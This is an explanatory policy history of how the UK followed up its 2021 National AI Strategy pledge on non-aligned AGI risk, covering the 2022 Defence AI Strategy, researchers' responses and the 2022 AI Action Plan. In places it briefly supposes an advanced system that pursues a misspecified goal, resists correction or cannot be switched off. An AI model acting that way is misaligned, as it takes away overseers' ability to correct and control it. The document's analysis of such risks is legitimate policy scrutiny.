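# What followed the UK's 2021 commitment on long-term AGI risk, up to the Frontier AI Taskforce

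## What the government promised in September 2021

The *National AI Strategy*, published by Boris Johnson's Conservative government on 22 September 2021, is the UK's first ten-year plan for artificial intelligence (AI). Most of it concerns investment, skills and the use of AI by business. But in one short section, about a page out of some sixty, the government declared that it took the long-term risk of artificial general intelligence seriously. It also promised to assess long-term risks from AI and to work with security bodies and researchers on catastrophic ones. In 2023 Rishi Sunak's government set up the Frontier AI Taskforce, which became the AI Safety Institute and, in 2025, the AI Security Institute. It is harder to establish how much officials did about the 2021 promises before the Taskforce was set up, and whether any of that work contributed to its creation.

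The strategy has three pillars: investment in what AI research and business need (people, data, computing power and finance), the spread of AI to every sector and region, and governance. The section on long-term risk comes at the end of the governance pillar. Ministers did little to advertise it. The UK government's launch press release, *New ten-year plan to make the UK a global AI superpower*, quotes fifteen people but does not mention AGI or catastrophic risk. The written statement to Parliament from the Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport (DCMS), *National Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (2021), does not mention them either.

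### The terms

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means AI able to do most intellectual tasks that people can do. "Narrow" AI does one kind of task, such as filtering spam or predicting the shape of a protein. In the strategy, the UK government gave a working definition of AI (roughly, machines that do tasks normally requiring human intelligence, especially if they learn from data how to do them), but it did not define AGI in the passages that discuss it. *Concrete actionable policies relevant to AI safety*, a paper on the Effective Altruism Forum, uses a stricter definition of AGI, describing it as able to do tasks of any type.

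Two similar phrases can be confused with AGI. The government called AI a "general purpose technology", like James Watt's steam engine, which means only that it has many uses. "General-purpose AI" is the usual name for systems such as chatbots that can already handle a range of tasks, and the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) warns readers against confusing it with AGI. British officials later moved away from the term "AGI", so a document that doesn't use it might still address the 2021 concern. In a paper on scenarios for 2030, the UK government argued that a model's risks come from its capabilities and how people use it, and that a model could be dangerous without being an AGI.

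The strategy used the term "non-aligned" for AI whose goals or behaviour do not match what people intend. The worry is that a capable system might pursue a badly specified goal very effectively and be hard to correct, even if neither it nor its makers are malicious.

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of permanent, drastic damage to humanity's future. Catastrophic risk is a wider category that also includes very large disasters from which humanity could recover. The government promised work on "catastrophic" risks without defining the word. In the strategy's passage on AGI, "existential" appears only in a footnote, in the title of a 2016 magazine article. Two years later the two ideas had become somewhat less distinct. The government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* refers to some experts' fear that humanity could lose control of advanced systems, with "potentially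 catastrophic and permanent consequences". In 2021, though, an official could have worked on catastrophic risk from AI, such as the risk of an AI-assisted attack on the power grid, without considering AGI.

### The seven promises

Early in the strategy, under the heading "The longer term", the UK government noted that since the 1950s AI researchers had been promising breakthroughs that always stayed about 20 years away, and granted that AGI might seem like science fiction. It still took a "firm stance" in favour of watching how the technology evolved, taking the possibility of AGI seriously, and steering AI in a peaceful, human-aligned direction. In the same paragraph, however, it said its first focus was the economic and social effects of existing systems.

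The later section, "AI risk, safety, and long-term development", opens with the declaration. The government "takes the long term risk of non-aligned Artificial General Intelligence" seriously, along with the unforeseeable changes that AGI would mean for the UK and the world. The text then turns at once to present dangers: deepfakes, misinformation from authoritarian regimes, and attacks on consumers or critical infrastructure. Taken alone, the declaration obliged nobody to do anything. The obligations are in the paragraphs that follow and in a list of ten numbered actions at the end of the pillar. There are seven that bear on risk:

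1. The Office for AI, a government unit, would coordinate "cross-government processes to accurately assess long term AI safety and risks". The two examples were evaluating technical expertise in government and evaluating the value of research infrastructure. This is action 9 on the list, the assessment promise.
2. The government would monitor progress in AI in a more precise and timely way, because developments were coming so fast.
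3. The National Resilience Strategy, which the government was still preparing, would include a review of its approach to emerging technologies.
4. The Ministry of Defence would set out how it develops and uses AI (action 6).
5. The National AI Research and Innovation Programme, a new funding programme, would support safety through its emphasis on AI theory.
6. Central government would work with the national security apparatus to consider both narrow and more general AI as a top-level security issue.
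7. Together with security bodies, the armed forces and leading researchers, the government would try to "understand how to anticipate and prevent catastrophic risks". This is action 10, the catastrophic-risk promise.

The government also said it would use its powers under the National Security and Investment Act against a small number of "potentially concerning actors". Those powers let it screen investments, and have little to do with how an advanced AI system might behave.

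The seven promises differ in how closely they relate to AGI. A review of emerging technologies could cover AI only briefly. Details of how the armed forces use AI would mostly concern tools in service or on order, although the Ministry of Defence's Defence AI Strategy of June 2022 did touch on larger risks. UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), the public research funder, was to run the research programme, and the National AI Strategy sets out five aims for it. They include low-power AI, human-AI interaction, reasoning, the mathematics behind AI, and work to make systems responsible and trustworthy. None of the five mentions alignment or the control of advanced systems, so any help with long-term safety would probably have been a by-product.

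That leaves the assessment promise, the catastrophic-risk promise, and the promises to monitor progress in AI more closely and to treat AI as a top-level security issue. Only the first two are on the numbered list, and they are the closest thing in the strategy to a plan for acting on the AGI declaration.

### Who was to deliver, and on what terms

The Office for AI, a joint unit of DCMS and the Department for Business, Energy and Industrial Strategy (BEIS), was responsible for delivering the whole strategy. The BEIS minister George Freeman said in a written answer to a parliamentary question, *Artificial Intelligence* (2022), that the unit reported to directors in both departments and was accountable to both Secretaries of State. According to DCMS's *Government Response to the House of Lords Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence* (2021), published seven months before the strategy,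 the use of AI inside government was the responsibility of the Government Digital Service, which answered to a minister in the Cabinet Office. The Lords had asked for a Cabinet committee to coordinate AI policy. A small joint unit without a minister of its own was therefore supposed to coordinate an assessment across all departments, including the defence and security ones.

The job of holding the government to account went to the AI Council, an expert committee dating from 2019, but the Council was poorly placed to do it. Under the UK government's *AI Council Terms of Reference*, members were unpaid volunteers who met once a quarter and gave about two days a quarter to the work. The five tasks listed in the terms include advising ministers, sharing expertise and scanning for new AI technologies and their impact, but not holding the government to account. Civil servants from the Office for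 AI served as the secretariat, arranging and minuting meetings. They also advised on the Council's annual priorities, so the government helped set the agenda of the body meant to scrutinise it. The Council did have some leverage, because departments were supposed to respond to its recommendations by the following meeting.

Long-term risk was not among the AI Council's priorities either. The UK government's *AI Council* page lists three areas of focus: public understanding of AI (including "tackling negative perceptions"), skills and diversity, and data sharing. Some of the 19 members listed, such as Lila Ibrahim of the AI company DeepMind, would have known the debate about AGI well. But a committee asked to improve AI's public image was an odd choice to press ministers about catastrophic risks.

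The government also promised two documents that would have made scrutiny easier. The first was a detailed and measurable plan for carrying out the first stage of the strategy, due "later this year" according to the introduction and "in the near future" according to the closing pages. DCMS told Parliament that the Office for AI would publish it. The second was a set of quantitative indicators, to be published separately and at regular intervals. Ten months later, in the UK government's *National AI Strategy AI Action Plan* (2022), officials were still "committed to developing appropriate metrics".

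Without such a plan, the wording of the actions matters more. Action 1 on the governance list was a white paper (a formal statement of policy proposals) on AI regulation, due in early 2022. Because the list gave a date, anyone could see that the paper came about a year late. Action 6 committed the Ministry of Defence to publishing something. The two AGI-related actions have no deadline on the list, no budget, no named official and no promised publication. The body of the section assigns the assessment promise to the Office for AI, but the catastrophic-risk promise has no lead beyond the Office's general duty to deliver the strategy. It is also a promise to "understand" something, which officials can do without producing anything that outsiders could check.

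A summary table near the front of the strategy sorts the main actions into time bands. It places work with security bodies and researchers on catastrophic risks in the open-ended band "next 12 months and beyond", and describes the aim slightly differently, as finding out which public sector actions could safely advance AI and mitigate such risks. The table doesn't include the assessment promise. The closest item is a promise to establish medium- and long-term horizon scanning functions for AI safety, which would search systematically for risks and developments that have not yet arrived. The web version of the strategy gives 6 to 12 months for this, which would mean September 2022 at the latest, while the PDF gives "next 6 months", or March 2022. Horizon scanning is not among the ten actions.

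Outside researchers noticed at once that the commitments lacked funding. Toby Ord of Oxford and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of Cambridge, who both worked on existential risk, praised the government for recognising its responsibility to anticipate and manage unprecedented risks. They also called on it to fund its commitments on horizon scanning, monitoring and safety research in the coming Spending Review, which sets departmental budgets. That review did raise public research spending by £5.2 billion, to £20 billion a year by 2024/25. But in January 2022 Freeman could not give the Office for AI's budget for the coming financial year, as departments were still working it out. He picked out two commitments from the strategy, the research programme and a scheme to develop AI outside London and the South East.

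### What would count as delivery

With promises as loose as these, "did the government keep them?" is too blunt a question. It helps to separate three kinds of evidence.

The weakest evidence of follow-through is a later government document that restates the promise. Restating it shows that somebody remembered it, and perhaps that ministers still wanted to be associated with it, but takes almost no effort.

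Identifiable work is better evidence, such as a team with a remit, a meeting with known participants, a contract, a new post, or an official who can describe what they did. A count of civil servants with machine-learning expertise would be enough for the assessment promise. The work also has to fit the promise, which the strategy's own examples make hard to judge. The government had separately promised a review of the UK's computing capacity under the investment pillar. An official could present that review as an evaluation of "the value of research infrastructure", and so as progress on long-term risk, even if nobody involved had thought about risk.

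Publication is the strongest evidence, because outsiders can read the result and judge whether it deals with the subject. But it is a demanding standard for actions that came with no promise to publish. A civil servant could have sent a minister an excellent assessment of AGI risk in 2022 that was never published.

How strongly a lack of public evidence suggests that promised work did not happen therefore depends on how likely that work was to leave a public trace. Suppose, for illustration, that someone starts out thinking there is a 50% chance that a piece of work took place. If such work would leave a trace four times out of five, and a thorough search finds nothing, the chance that it happened falls to about 17%. If the work is secret and would leave a trace only one time in ten, the same search result lowers the chance only to about 47%. The real probabilities are unknown, but the difference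 between the two cases is large on any plausible figures.

The civilian promises belong nearer the first case. Civilian units advertise jobs, let contracts and answer parliamentary questions, and the AI Council worked under a "presumption of openness", with published summaries of its meetings. If the Office for AI had been running a substantial cross-government assessment for a year, some sign of it should have become public, though an internal note might not have. The promise to treat AI as a top-level security issue is nearer the second case. The intelligence agencies could be expected to stay silent whether they were working hard on AGI or ignoring it, so their silence is not evidence of secret work or of inaction. Secrecy does not excuse the Ministry of Defence, because it promised a publication.

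The catastrophic-risk promise falls on both sides of this line. Its security and defence half could have gone ahead without anyone outside knowing. Work with the "leading researchers" would have been harder to keep private, because many of them were at universities, where people talk and publish. Ord and Ó hÉigeartaigh had publicly offered their institutes' help as soon as the strategy appeared. If officials accepted offers of that kind, there should be people able to say so.

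## The Defence AI Strategy of June 2022 and its line on existential risk

In 2021 the Ministry of Defence promised to set out how it develops and uses AI. It did so in the *Defence Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (2022), or Defence AI Strategy, published on 15 June 2022, nine months after the National AI Strategy. Most of the document explains how the armed forces should adopt AI faster, but the ministry also undertook to consider "extreme and even existential risks" from the technology. As a written commitment, this went further than the government had gone in 2021.

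### A plan for faster adoption

Ben Wallace, the defence secretary, complained in the foreword that people too often spoke of AI as a potential threat. He accepted that AI was a threat in the hands of adversaries, and concluded that the UK must not let them gain the advantage. Russia had launched its full-scale invasion of Ukraine less than four months earlier. The ministry already had more than 200 AI research and development programmes, from swarming drones to predicting when equipment would need maintenance, but it wanted a "step change" in pace.

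The strategy has four objectives:

1. Make the ministry and the armed forces "AI ready", by training staff, recruiting specialists and putting data and computing in order.
2. Adopt AI quickly and widely for military advantage. This covers both mature tools ("AI Now") and research on later generations ("AI Next").
3. Strengthen the British companies and universities that work on AI for defence and security.
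4. Shape AI development around the world to promote security, stability and democratic values.

The passage on existential risk belongs to the fourth objective.

Several units and officials shared responsibility for AI in defence. The Defence AI and Autonomy Unit, which dates from 2018, set policy, including on ethics and on how much risk to accept. The Defence AI Centre, which had started work in a limited form in April 2022, handled research and technical matters. According to Defence Digital's *The Defence AI Centre* (2022), three parts of the ministry led the centre jointly: Defence Digital, the Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, and a group within the procurement organisation that explores new capabilities. The second permanent secretary (the ministry's second most senior civil servant) and the vice chief of the defence staff were to oversee all of this work.

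### What section 5.3 commits the ministry to

In Section 5.3, "Develop future security policy", the Ministry of Defence says that AI and its security risks are changing quickly. It commits to keeping a broad view of threats, "considering extreme and even existential risks which may arise", and to making sure that its risk management takes account of the uncertainty and adapts to it.

The second half of the commitment would have been harder to carry out. Elsewhere in the strategy, the ministry planned to keep each AI risk as low as reasonably practicable, a rule it already applied to safety-critical equipment. That rule suits a hazard whose likelihood engineers can estimate, because they can compare the benefit of a further precaution with its cost. It gives much less guidance about an unprecedented event, and the ministry did not explain how its practices would change to deal with one.

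The Defence AI Strategy said the Ministry of Defence's science and technology programme would work with outside experts to track where AI was heading and use what they learned in defence planning. The ministry would also support the National Science and Technology Council, then a new body under the Prime Minister, and the Office for Science and Technology Strategy. It would provide them with intelligence, analysis and specialist knowledge, gained for example through wargames, red-teaming (having a team attack one's own plans or systems to find their weaknesses) and scenario studies. It would work with allies, academics and civil society on strategic studies of AI in defence. The strategy also proposed learning from finance, where firms compete fiercely and at high speed but have protocols to limit shocks.

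These are sensible methods for a danger that has no track record. A wargame can explore how ministers would react to an AI system that nobody can switch off. But section 5.3 doesn't require anyone to choose that scenario, so a wargame about deepfakes in an election would have met the commitment.

The commitment has the same gaps as the catastrophic-risk promise of 2021. The ministry gave it no deadline, budget or named official, did not define "extreme" or "existential", and did not promise to publish any results. The study of extreme risk is not among the four immediate priorities listed at the end of the strategy, which are better-organised data, the Defence AI Centre, the ministry's approach to safe and responsible use, and technology roadmaps.

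It is not entirely clear what "existential" meant here. In defence circles the word often means a threat to a state's survival, and the passages that follow are about nuclear weapons and other weapons of mass destruction, so an official could have written the line with those threats in mind. But researchers who study human extinction had commented on drafts of the strategy, and they took the line as a response to their recommendations. The ministry may well have chosen a phrase that both groups could accept.

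### General AI in the rest of the strategy

The strategy mentions general AI by name only in an overview diagram of five levels of autonomy, which range from equipment that a person operates directly to "highly autonomous" systems. Narrow AI covers the top three levels, and general AI only the highest. The ministry describes a system at that highest level as making independent decisions "within human-defined goals". This assumes that the system will keep to those goals, which a non-aligned AI might not do.

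The chapter on adoption uses a similar-sounding term, "Broad AI", in a diagram of how military AI might evolve. The ministry lists narrow AI under this term, along with research topics such as meta-learning (systems that learn how to learn) and machine common sense. These topics point towards more flexible systems, but the ministry presents them as technology it would like to have. It also promises in this chapter to do horizon scanning, with close links to universities and leading companies, so that defence keeps up with breakthroughs. Officials doing that work could have noticed signs of AGI, but their brief was to find technology worth adopting.

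A passage about suppliers comes closer to addressing alignment. The ministry expected responsible AI suppliers to follow "cutting-edge research on technical AI safety", interpretability (working out what goes on inside a model) and formal methods for checking that a system does what it should. Suppliers would also have to tell the ministry about the limits and possible misuses of their products. These demands are useful, and some of the research would matter for AGI too. But they apply to products the ministry might buy, and a dangerous general system could come from a company that had never sold anything to the armed forces.

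In its survey of Britain's strengths in AI, the ministry named four centres with expertise in AI ethics and safety, including Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a think tank.

### The dangers the ministry described

The ministry wrote in most detail about escalation. It expected growing numbers of AI-enabled systems on the battlefield, acting faster than people can and sometimes in unexpected ways. An odd manoeuvre might be deliberate, or come from a cyber-attack or from several systems interacting in unforeseen ways. Some machines would malfunction, particularly if a country had cut corners on safety to get them into service. An opponent might not be able to tell which of these had happened, or whether a person was in charge. If the opponent's systems responded automatically, fighting could spread before either government had decided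 on it. The ministry's remedies were codes of conduct, shared methods for testing weapons, and talks with allies and potential adversaries.

The risks were more serious where nuclear weapons were involved. Threats to satellites and computer networks already complicated deterrence, and the Ministry of Defence thought AI could complicate it further, for instance by encouraging escalation at machine speed. But it also thought better modelling might lead to better-informed decisions and fewer miscalculations. It also worried that new weapons of mass destruction might emerge.

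The strategy's main concern about proliferation was states passing AI to armed groups that fight on their behalf, and it proposed controls on hardware and on the movement of data. It also warned that disinformation using deepfakes could turn the public against military operations or, in an extreme case, paralyse national decision-making.

Several of these dangers could be catastrophic, and a nuclear war could be existential. But they all start with people using AI against each other or with a military system failing during a confrontation, whereas the non-aligned system of the 2021 declaration could be dangerous in peacetime and without any enemy. The ministry came closest to this concern when it wrote that reduced human involvement in operations, "or even control over" them, might set off spirals of violence. Even there, the cause is commanders handing too much to machines in war. The strategy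 does not discuss how a general system might resist correction or gain influence that nobody intended.

The ministry also wrote, "As an enabling technology, AI is not itself a threat," which seems to contradict this. The sentence introduces a passage on deterring adversaries and follows a long discussion of malfunctions, so it should not carry too much weight. Still, officials who had thought hard about non-aligned AGI would probably have phrased it differently.

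The firmest promise in this part of the strategy is that, however the UK used AI in strategic systems, the ministry would ensure that "human political control of our nuclear weapons is maintained at all times". The ministry also urged other nuclear states to promise the same. The word "political" suggests that the decision to fire must stay with elected leaders, not just any human. The pledge makes one route to catastrophe less likely but does not rule it out, because it leaves room for AI in early warning or planning. A prime minister with a few minutes to judge a warning from an AI system would have kept political control, but might in practice depend heavily on the system.

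### The companion policy

Alongside the strategy, the Ministry of Defence published *Ambitious, Safe, Responsible* (2022), a policy statement on how it would use AI. The statement contains five ethical principles, which the ministry developed over more than 18 months with the government's Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation, consulting over 100 experts. Officials must assess a system's effects on people. A human must be clearly responsible for the system, and those who work with it must understand it well enough for their role. Officials must also guard against bias and unintended harm, and be able to show that the system is reliable and secure.

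The ministry did not rule out AI in weapons. It said that weapons which identify, select and attack targets must have "context-appropriate human involvement". A person could provide this by setting the limits within which the weapon operates, without approving each shot. Its example was the defence of a ship against hypersonic missiles, where a human might react too slowly. The ministry also said that the UK had no fully autonomous weapons and did not intend to develop any.

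The ministry listed unpredictability as a challenge, especially when a system enters new surroundings or keeps learning after deployment, along with side effects on other systems and on human behaviour. Work on these problems could also help with more capable AI, but the policy was about equipment that defence itself uses and did not mention existential risk. The ministry compared AI to electricity, where planners first decide what a large system should do and engineers deal with electrical safety later, during design and use. It therefore preferred to start from ambitious ideas and rejected early limits as arbitrary and likely to date quickly. That approach is reasonable for a logistics project, but leaving safety until after the decision to build would be much riskier with a system that might be uncontrollable once built.

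An annex describes the AI Ethics Advisory Panel, an informal group that advised the second permanent secretary and could not take decisions. It had met three times by June 2022. Its members included ministry officials, a lieutenant general, ethicists, people from industry and Richard Moyes of Article 36, an organisation that campaigns on weapons. Nobody from the Centre for Long-Term Resilience or the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk was listed. The ministry said the panel had played no part in its policy on autonomous weapons or on AI safety, the subject closest to section 5.3. Independent technical advice and review were to come from the separate Defence Science Expert Committee.

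### The response from three research centres

About a week later Whittlestone, Cooke and five colleagues published a joint assessment, *The UK Defence AI Strategy*. Five of the seven worked at the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, including Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who had called in 2021 for the government to fund its commitments. The other two came from the Centre for Long-Term Resilience and the Centre for the Governance of AI. The researchers were broadly pleased with the strategy, and quoted the line about existential risks first among the commitments they welcomed. They also welcomed the plans for new testing methods, the expectations of suppliers and the willingness to talk to potential adversaries.

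They argued that armed forces need to recognise the risk of increasingly powerful systems doing harm that nobody intended, as well as the risk of misuse by adversaries. The ministry's own examples tend to obscure this point, which is much closer to the 2021 declaration than anything in the strategy's account of deepfakes or proliferation.

The researchers doubted whether the ministry could do what it said. It repeatedly said it would apply existing safety rules to AI, but also accepted that AI needed new kinds of testing. The researchers wanted it to re-examine those rules and explain how it would keep unreliable AI out of weapons and command systems. They were uneasy about the stress on speed and thought caution might sometimes serve defence better. They asked for red lines to be set in advance, since a simple statistical model with fixed settings is very different from a system that keeps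 learning in the field. They suggested hiring people who knew about AI safety and ethics, as well as general AI talent. To make responsibilities clear, they recommended a "three lines" model from business, in which one group manages a risk, a second oversees that work and a third checks it independently.

On extreme risks, Whittlestone and colleagues said it was "not clear how the MoD will ensure these are recognised in practice". People who are good at spotting faults in today's equipment may not be good at foreseeing a catastrophe. Whittlestone and colleagues therefore proposed a panel of experts in extreme risks and policy foresight to advise on how to identify, rank and reduce catastrophic risks from AI in defence, and they offered to help with it. Section 5.3 most lacked a group of people whose job was to think about these risks, and the panel would have been a cheap and specific way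 to provide one.

The authors also disclosed that they had commented on parts of earlier drafts and had been working with the ministry on what structures and policies it needed to reduce the risks of using AI. They described several of the commitments, including the line on existential risk, as reflecting their recommendations. The disclosure is better evidence than the line itself of what the catastrophic-risk promise had envisaged, because it shows named researchers in contact with defence officials before June 2022.

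It is harder to say how much difference they made. Researchers have a reason to present a policy they like as partly their own, and other people may have asked for the same wording. But they made the statement publicly, within days, when officials could easily have contradicted it. Their comments probably helped to get the line into the strategy, or at least to keep it there. The contact they describe was about defence's own use of AI, so it does not show that the ministry was assessing the risk from AGI built elsewhere.

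### What became of the promised follow-up

The Ministry of Defence did set deadlines for the strategy as a whole. Every major part of defence had to respond formally within six months, by mid-December 2022, and then write an AI plan or cover AI prominently in its other plans. The second permanent secretary and the vice chief would be responsible for an implementation plan and carry out an "AI Stocktake" each year, through a board they chaired jointly. The board would also oversee a refresh of the strategy after two years, in the summer of 2024.

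In March 2024 MPs on the Defence Sub-Committee asked about progress on the strategy (transcript in *Developing AI capacity and expertise in UK defence*, 2024). Paul Lincoln, then second permanent secretary, said that the ministry had made "substantial progress" on the actions under all four objectives and that he chaired an AI delivery group. He agreed to send details of the progress. James Cartlidge, the minister for defence procurement, admitted that results across the department were not always easy to measure. His own example was AI that helped keep naval helicopters in working order.

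The House of Commons Defence Committee was less satisfied in its January 2025 report. Two and a half years after the strategy was published, the committee could not tell which parts of defence had sent in the six-month responses. Only the Army had published a full AI strategy, in October 2023. The Navy had a roadmap but kept it private, and the ministry said that plans elsewhere were "maturing rapidly". Simona Soare, a professor at Lancaster University, told the inquiry that an implementation plan existed but was not public. The ministry had also missed one of the strategy's few dated technical targets, which was to have cloud computing by the end of 2022 for material classified as secret.

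By then the refresh was overdue. The Conservatives had lost power in July 2024, and the Defence Committee found no indication that the new Labour government meant to revise or replace the strategy. Faculty, a British AI company, had told the committee that progress in large language models had already made some of the strategy's key assumptions obsolete. Another witness, Edward Stringer, a retired RAF air marshal, doubted the value of a refresh because the field moved so fast that any new version would soon be out of date.

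The ministry does not appear to have published any of the yearly stocktakes or a refreshed strategy. It never promised to publish the stocktakes, so it may have done them internally. When the Committee examined the strategy, it was concerned with slow adoption. It complained of a "say-do gap" and wanted action plans that would give industry confidence to invest. Few people defended Section 5.3 in that debate, because MPs were pressing the ministry to move faster.

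There is no public sign of the advisory panel on extreme risks either, which is fairly good evidence that it was never set up. The ministry named the members of its ethics panel and later published minutes, so it would probably have disclosed another panel of outside experts. But a secret wargame on losing control of an advanced AI system could have left no public trace.

### Later defence documents, 2024 to 2026

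The ethics panel continued to meet, mostly to discuss practical questions. The Ministry of Defence's *MOD AI Ethics Advisory Panel minutes 24 May 2024* (2024) record a discussion of new internal rules on dependable AI and of how to buy AI-enabled equipment quickly without reducing testing. Extreme risk was not on the agenda. The agency that manages Britain's submarines gave a presentation and restated the nuclear pledge, but as "human control", without the word "political". Taken literally, that wording would require only an officer's control. It was probably just a loose summary, as nothing else in the minutes suggests a change of policy.

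In February 2024, the government replied to a House of Lords committee on AI in weapons. *Proceed in Harmony* (2024), by Drone Wars, a group that campaigns against armed drones and is critical of the ministry, dismissed the reply as containing little new and repeating earlier statements such as the Defence AI Strategy.

The ministry's rules on dependable AI, published in November 2024, did produce a regular check. Under them, 17 defence organisations, from the Army to the UK Hydrographic Office, each appointed a senior officer for responsible AI, who must submit an assurance statement every year. The Ministry of Defence's *Laying the Groundwork* (2025) summarises the statements and describes the work as being at a "formative stage", with gaps in skills and data. The report is the closest public equivalent to the promised stocktake, but it covers how well each organisation follows the ethical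 principles. The ministry said explicitly that it did not address the wider impacts of adopting AI, and also mentioned that the ethics panel had by then met ten times and had advised on the 2022 strategy.

By 2026 defence leaders were writing about AI much more urgently. In the Ministry of Defence's *Putting Artificial Intelligence (AI) at the heart of UK Defence* (2026), a letter to staff, the defence secretary, John Healey, and four senior colleagues wrote that AI capabilities were doubling every four months, and that Britain would lose its military advantage unless it adopted AI faster than its adversaries. They announced a taskforce to get AI to the front line and promised a new "Defence Strategic Approach to AI", two years after the refresh had been due.

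Several actions in the letter could help the ministry understand dangerous AI. The ministry would produce a regularly updated briefing on what the most advanced models could do, and an assessment of how AI changes deterrence. It would also work with the AI Security Institute, the successor to the Frontier AI Taskforce, to explore ways of rapidly testing any model from any supplier. These plans are more concrete than the monitoring in section 5.3. But their purpose is to make AI dependable enough for military use and to keep track of rivals, and the leaders did not repeat the 2022 commitment on existential risks.

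Spending and new partnerships reflected the same priorities. In *The United Kingdom’s Military AI Ambitions Need Guardrails*, Cole and Wilkinson (2026) put planned British spending on autonomous systems at more than $6.6 billion by 2030. They also described two agreements by the new prime minister, Andy Burnham. An August 2026 agreement with Ukraine lets Britain train military AI on battlefield data, and a September agreement with the United States covers AI and autonomy. Cole and Wilkinson called for mandatory testing and more openness about how the armed forces use AI, and warned that rapid investment could otherwise weaken the security it was meant to provide. They cited, among other reasons, a July 2026 attack in which a fully autonomous Russian drone killed three Ukrainian civilians, reportedly the first documented case of its kind in the war.

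## The AI Action Plan and the regulation paper of 18 July 2022

On 18 July 2022 the government published two documents on AI. The AI Action Plan reported progress on the National AI Strategy, then ten months old. The regulation paper described how ministers wanted to regulate AI, ahead of a white paper that was already late. Neither document mentions AGI. The omission matters more in the AI Action Plan, which reported on the government's promises, than in the regulation paper, which was mainly about the work of regulators.

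### What the AI Action Plan reported

The AI Action Plan mostly lists what departments had already done, with a paragraph at the end of each pillar about the next twelve months. The UK government nevertheless presented it as the delivery plan it had promised in 2021. In their foreword, Nadine Dorries, the culture secretary, and Kwasi Kwarteng, the business secretary, called it the first update on AI activity across government since the strategy.

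The AI Action Plan has 14 entries under the governance pillar but does not match them to the strategy's ten numbered actions. The table pairs each action with the closest entry.

| Action promised in September 2021 | Closest entry in July 2022 |
|---|---|
| 1. White paper on AI regulation, early 2022 | The July 2022 regulation paper, with the white paper now due towards the end of the year |
| 2. Roadmap for AI assurance (checks on whether AI systems are trustworthy) | Published |
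| 3. Pilot of an AI Standards Hub | Pilot announced |
| 4. Help to shape international rules and standards | Work in the OECD, Council of Europe, UNESCO and other bodies; £1 million for research on data justice |
| 5. Research on trustworthy AI through the national research programme | An £8.5 million programme on AI ethics and regulation |
| 6. Details of how the Ministry of Defence will use AI | Published |
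| 7. Standard for transparency about algorithms in government | Published, with the first pilots complete |
| 8. Updated guidance on AI ethics and safety in the public sector | None |
| 9. The assessment promise | None |
| 10. The catastrophic-risk promise | None |

The government could therefore report something on seven of the ten actions. The match for action 5 is loose, because officials did not connect the ethics programme with the national research programme named in the action. The other entries in the pillar covered data protection law, medical devices, access to health data, the Defence AI Centre, GCHQ and a forthcoming strategy on international technology policy.

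The looser promises on risk fared no better than actions 9 and 10. The government reported nothing about monitoring progress in AI more closely, horizon scanning for AI safety, or treating AI as a top-level security issue. The word "risk" does not appear in the plan. The government did not schedule this work for later either. For the following year it promised a white paper, more work on standards and continued influence abroad.

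### The nearest entries

GCHQ, which handles signals intelligence, is the only intelligence agency with an entry. Officials reported that it was developing internal policy for "ethical and legally compliant AI" and working with partners to keep their policies "highly aligned". "Aligned" here means only that different organisations' rules should match. GCHQ was setting rules for its own use of AI, which it could do well without considering what an advanced system built by someone else might do. The entry fulfils neither the assessment promise nor the catastrophic-risk promise.

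The defence policy statement, *Ambitious, Safe, Responsible*, fulfilled action 6, but it covers equipment that the armed forces use. The Defence AI Strategy was better evidence for action 10. The UK government could have cited the strategy's line on existential risks, and the ministry's contact with researchers over the drafts, as progress on catastrophic risk. Instead it listed the strategy under the second pillar, on spreading AI through the economy, and summarised the relevant part as addressing "AI-related global security policy challenges". Probably nobody compiling the plan was looking for evidence on action 10.

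The government had mentioned the National Security and Investment Act in the 2021 section on long-term risk. The AI Action Plan lists the Act in its first pillar, alongside scholarships, visas and other entries on skills and investment. The Act might stop a hostile state from acquiring a British AI laboratory, which would help against some catastrophic risks, but a company could build a dangerous system without being acquired.

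Officials listed the new review of the country's computing capacity as support for innovators. They did not connect it with risk or present it as progress on the assessment promise.

### How much the omission shows

The AI Action Plan was an overview, and it was incomplete on other subjects too. It has no entry for the guidance on ethics and safety in the public sector, an uncontroversial topic. It also leaves out a study of regulators' skills that the Office for AI had commissioned and that came out the same day. Ministers wanted to advertise the benefits of AI, so they may have been reluctant to mention catastrophe even if work was under way.

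However, officials did not set a high bar for inclusion. They included the Rural Payments Agency's crop map of England, a careers-service profile of the job of AI data scientist, and the tax authority's first steps towards an AI strategy. The Office for AI, which was responsible for the assessment promise, has several entries. If it had set up even a small cross-government group on long-term risk, officials could easily have added a sentence about it. The omission is fairly good evidence that little had happened on the assessment promise by July 2022.

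It is weaker evidence about work with the security agencies, which officials might have preferred not to disclose. Still, the GCHQ entry shows that they could describe an intelligence agency's work in one harmless sentence.

### The updates that did not follow

The government said it would update the AI Action Plan every year to show how it was delivering the strategy, to build up evidence for judging progress, and to make sure it was responding to "the latest and most impactful AI developments". A second edition would have been due in July 2023, but none appears to have been published. In September 2026 the UK government page for the plan still showed only the original publication date, with no later version. The *AI Opportunities Action Plan*, which the government published under Labour in January 2025, is a separate document, not a second edition. Ministers' response to it dealt with matters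 such as computing power and sites for data centres.

In the AI Action Plan, the government repeated its 2021 promise to develop indicators and said it was preparing baseline data on the size of the AI sector. These data appeared in the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's white paper. *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation* (2023) quoted an "AI Sector Study" that put the annual revenue of British AI companies at £10.6 billion and the number of full-time AI workers in them at more than 50,000. These figures are useful for industrial policy, but they can't be used to check whether the government had assessed a risk. The government does not seem to have followed them with the regular series of indicators.

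The missing second edition makes it harder to trace the origins of the Frontier AI Taskforce. The government had announced the Taskforce by July 2023, and an annual update on the National AI Strategy would have been the natural place to explain whether the Taskforce resulted from the 2021 promises.

### The scheme in the regulation paper

The second document of 18 July, the Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport's *Establishing a pro-innovation approach to regulating AI* (2022), is a 19-page outline of the department's "emerging thinking". The department asked for views by 26 September and promised the delayed white paper for late 2022.

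The department began with the problem of defining AI. The European Union had proposed a fairly fixed definition, which the department thought could miss some uses of AI and hold back innovation. But leaving the term entirely open would have confused businesses. The department therefore proposed two core characteristics and left each regulator to work out a more detailed definition for its own field.

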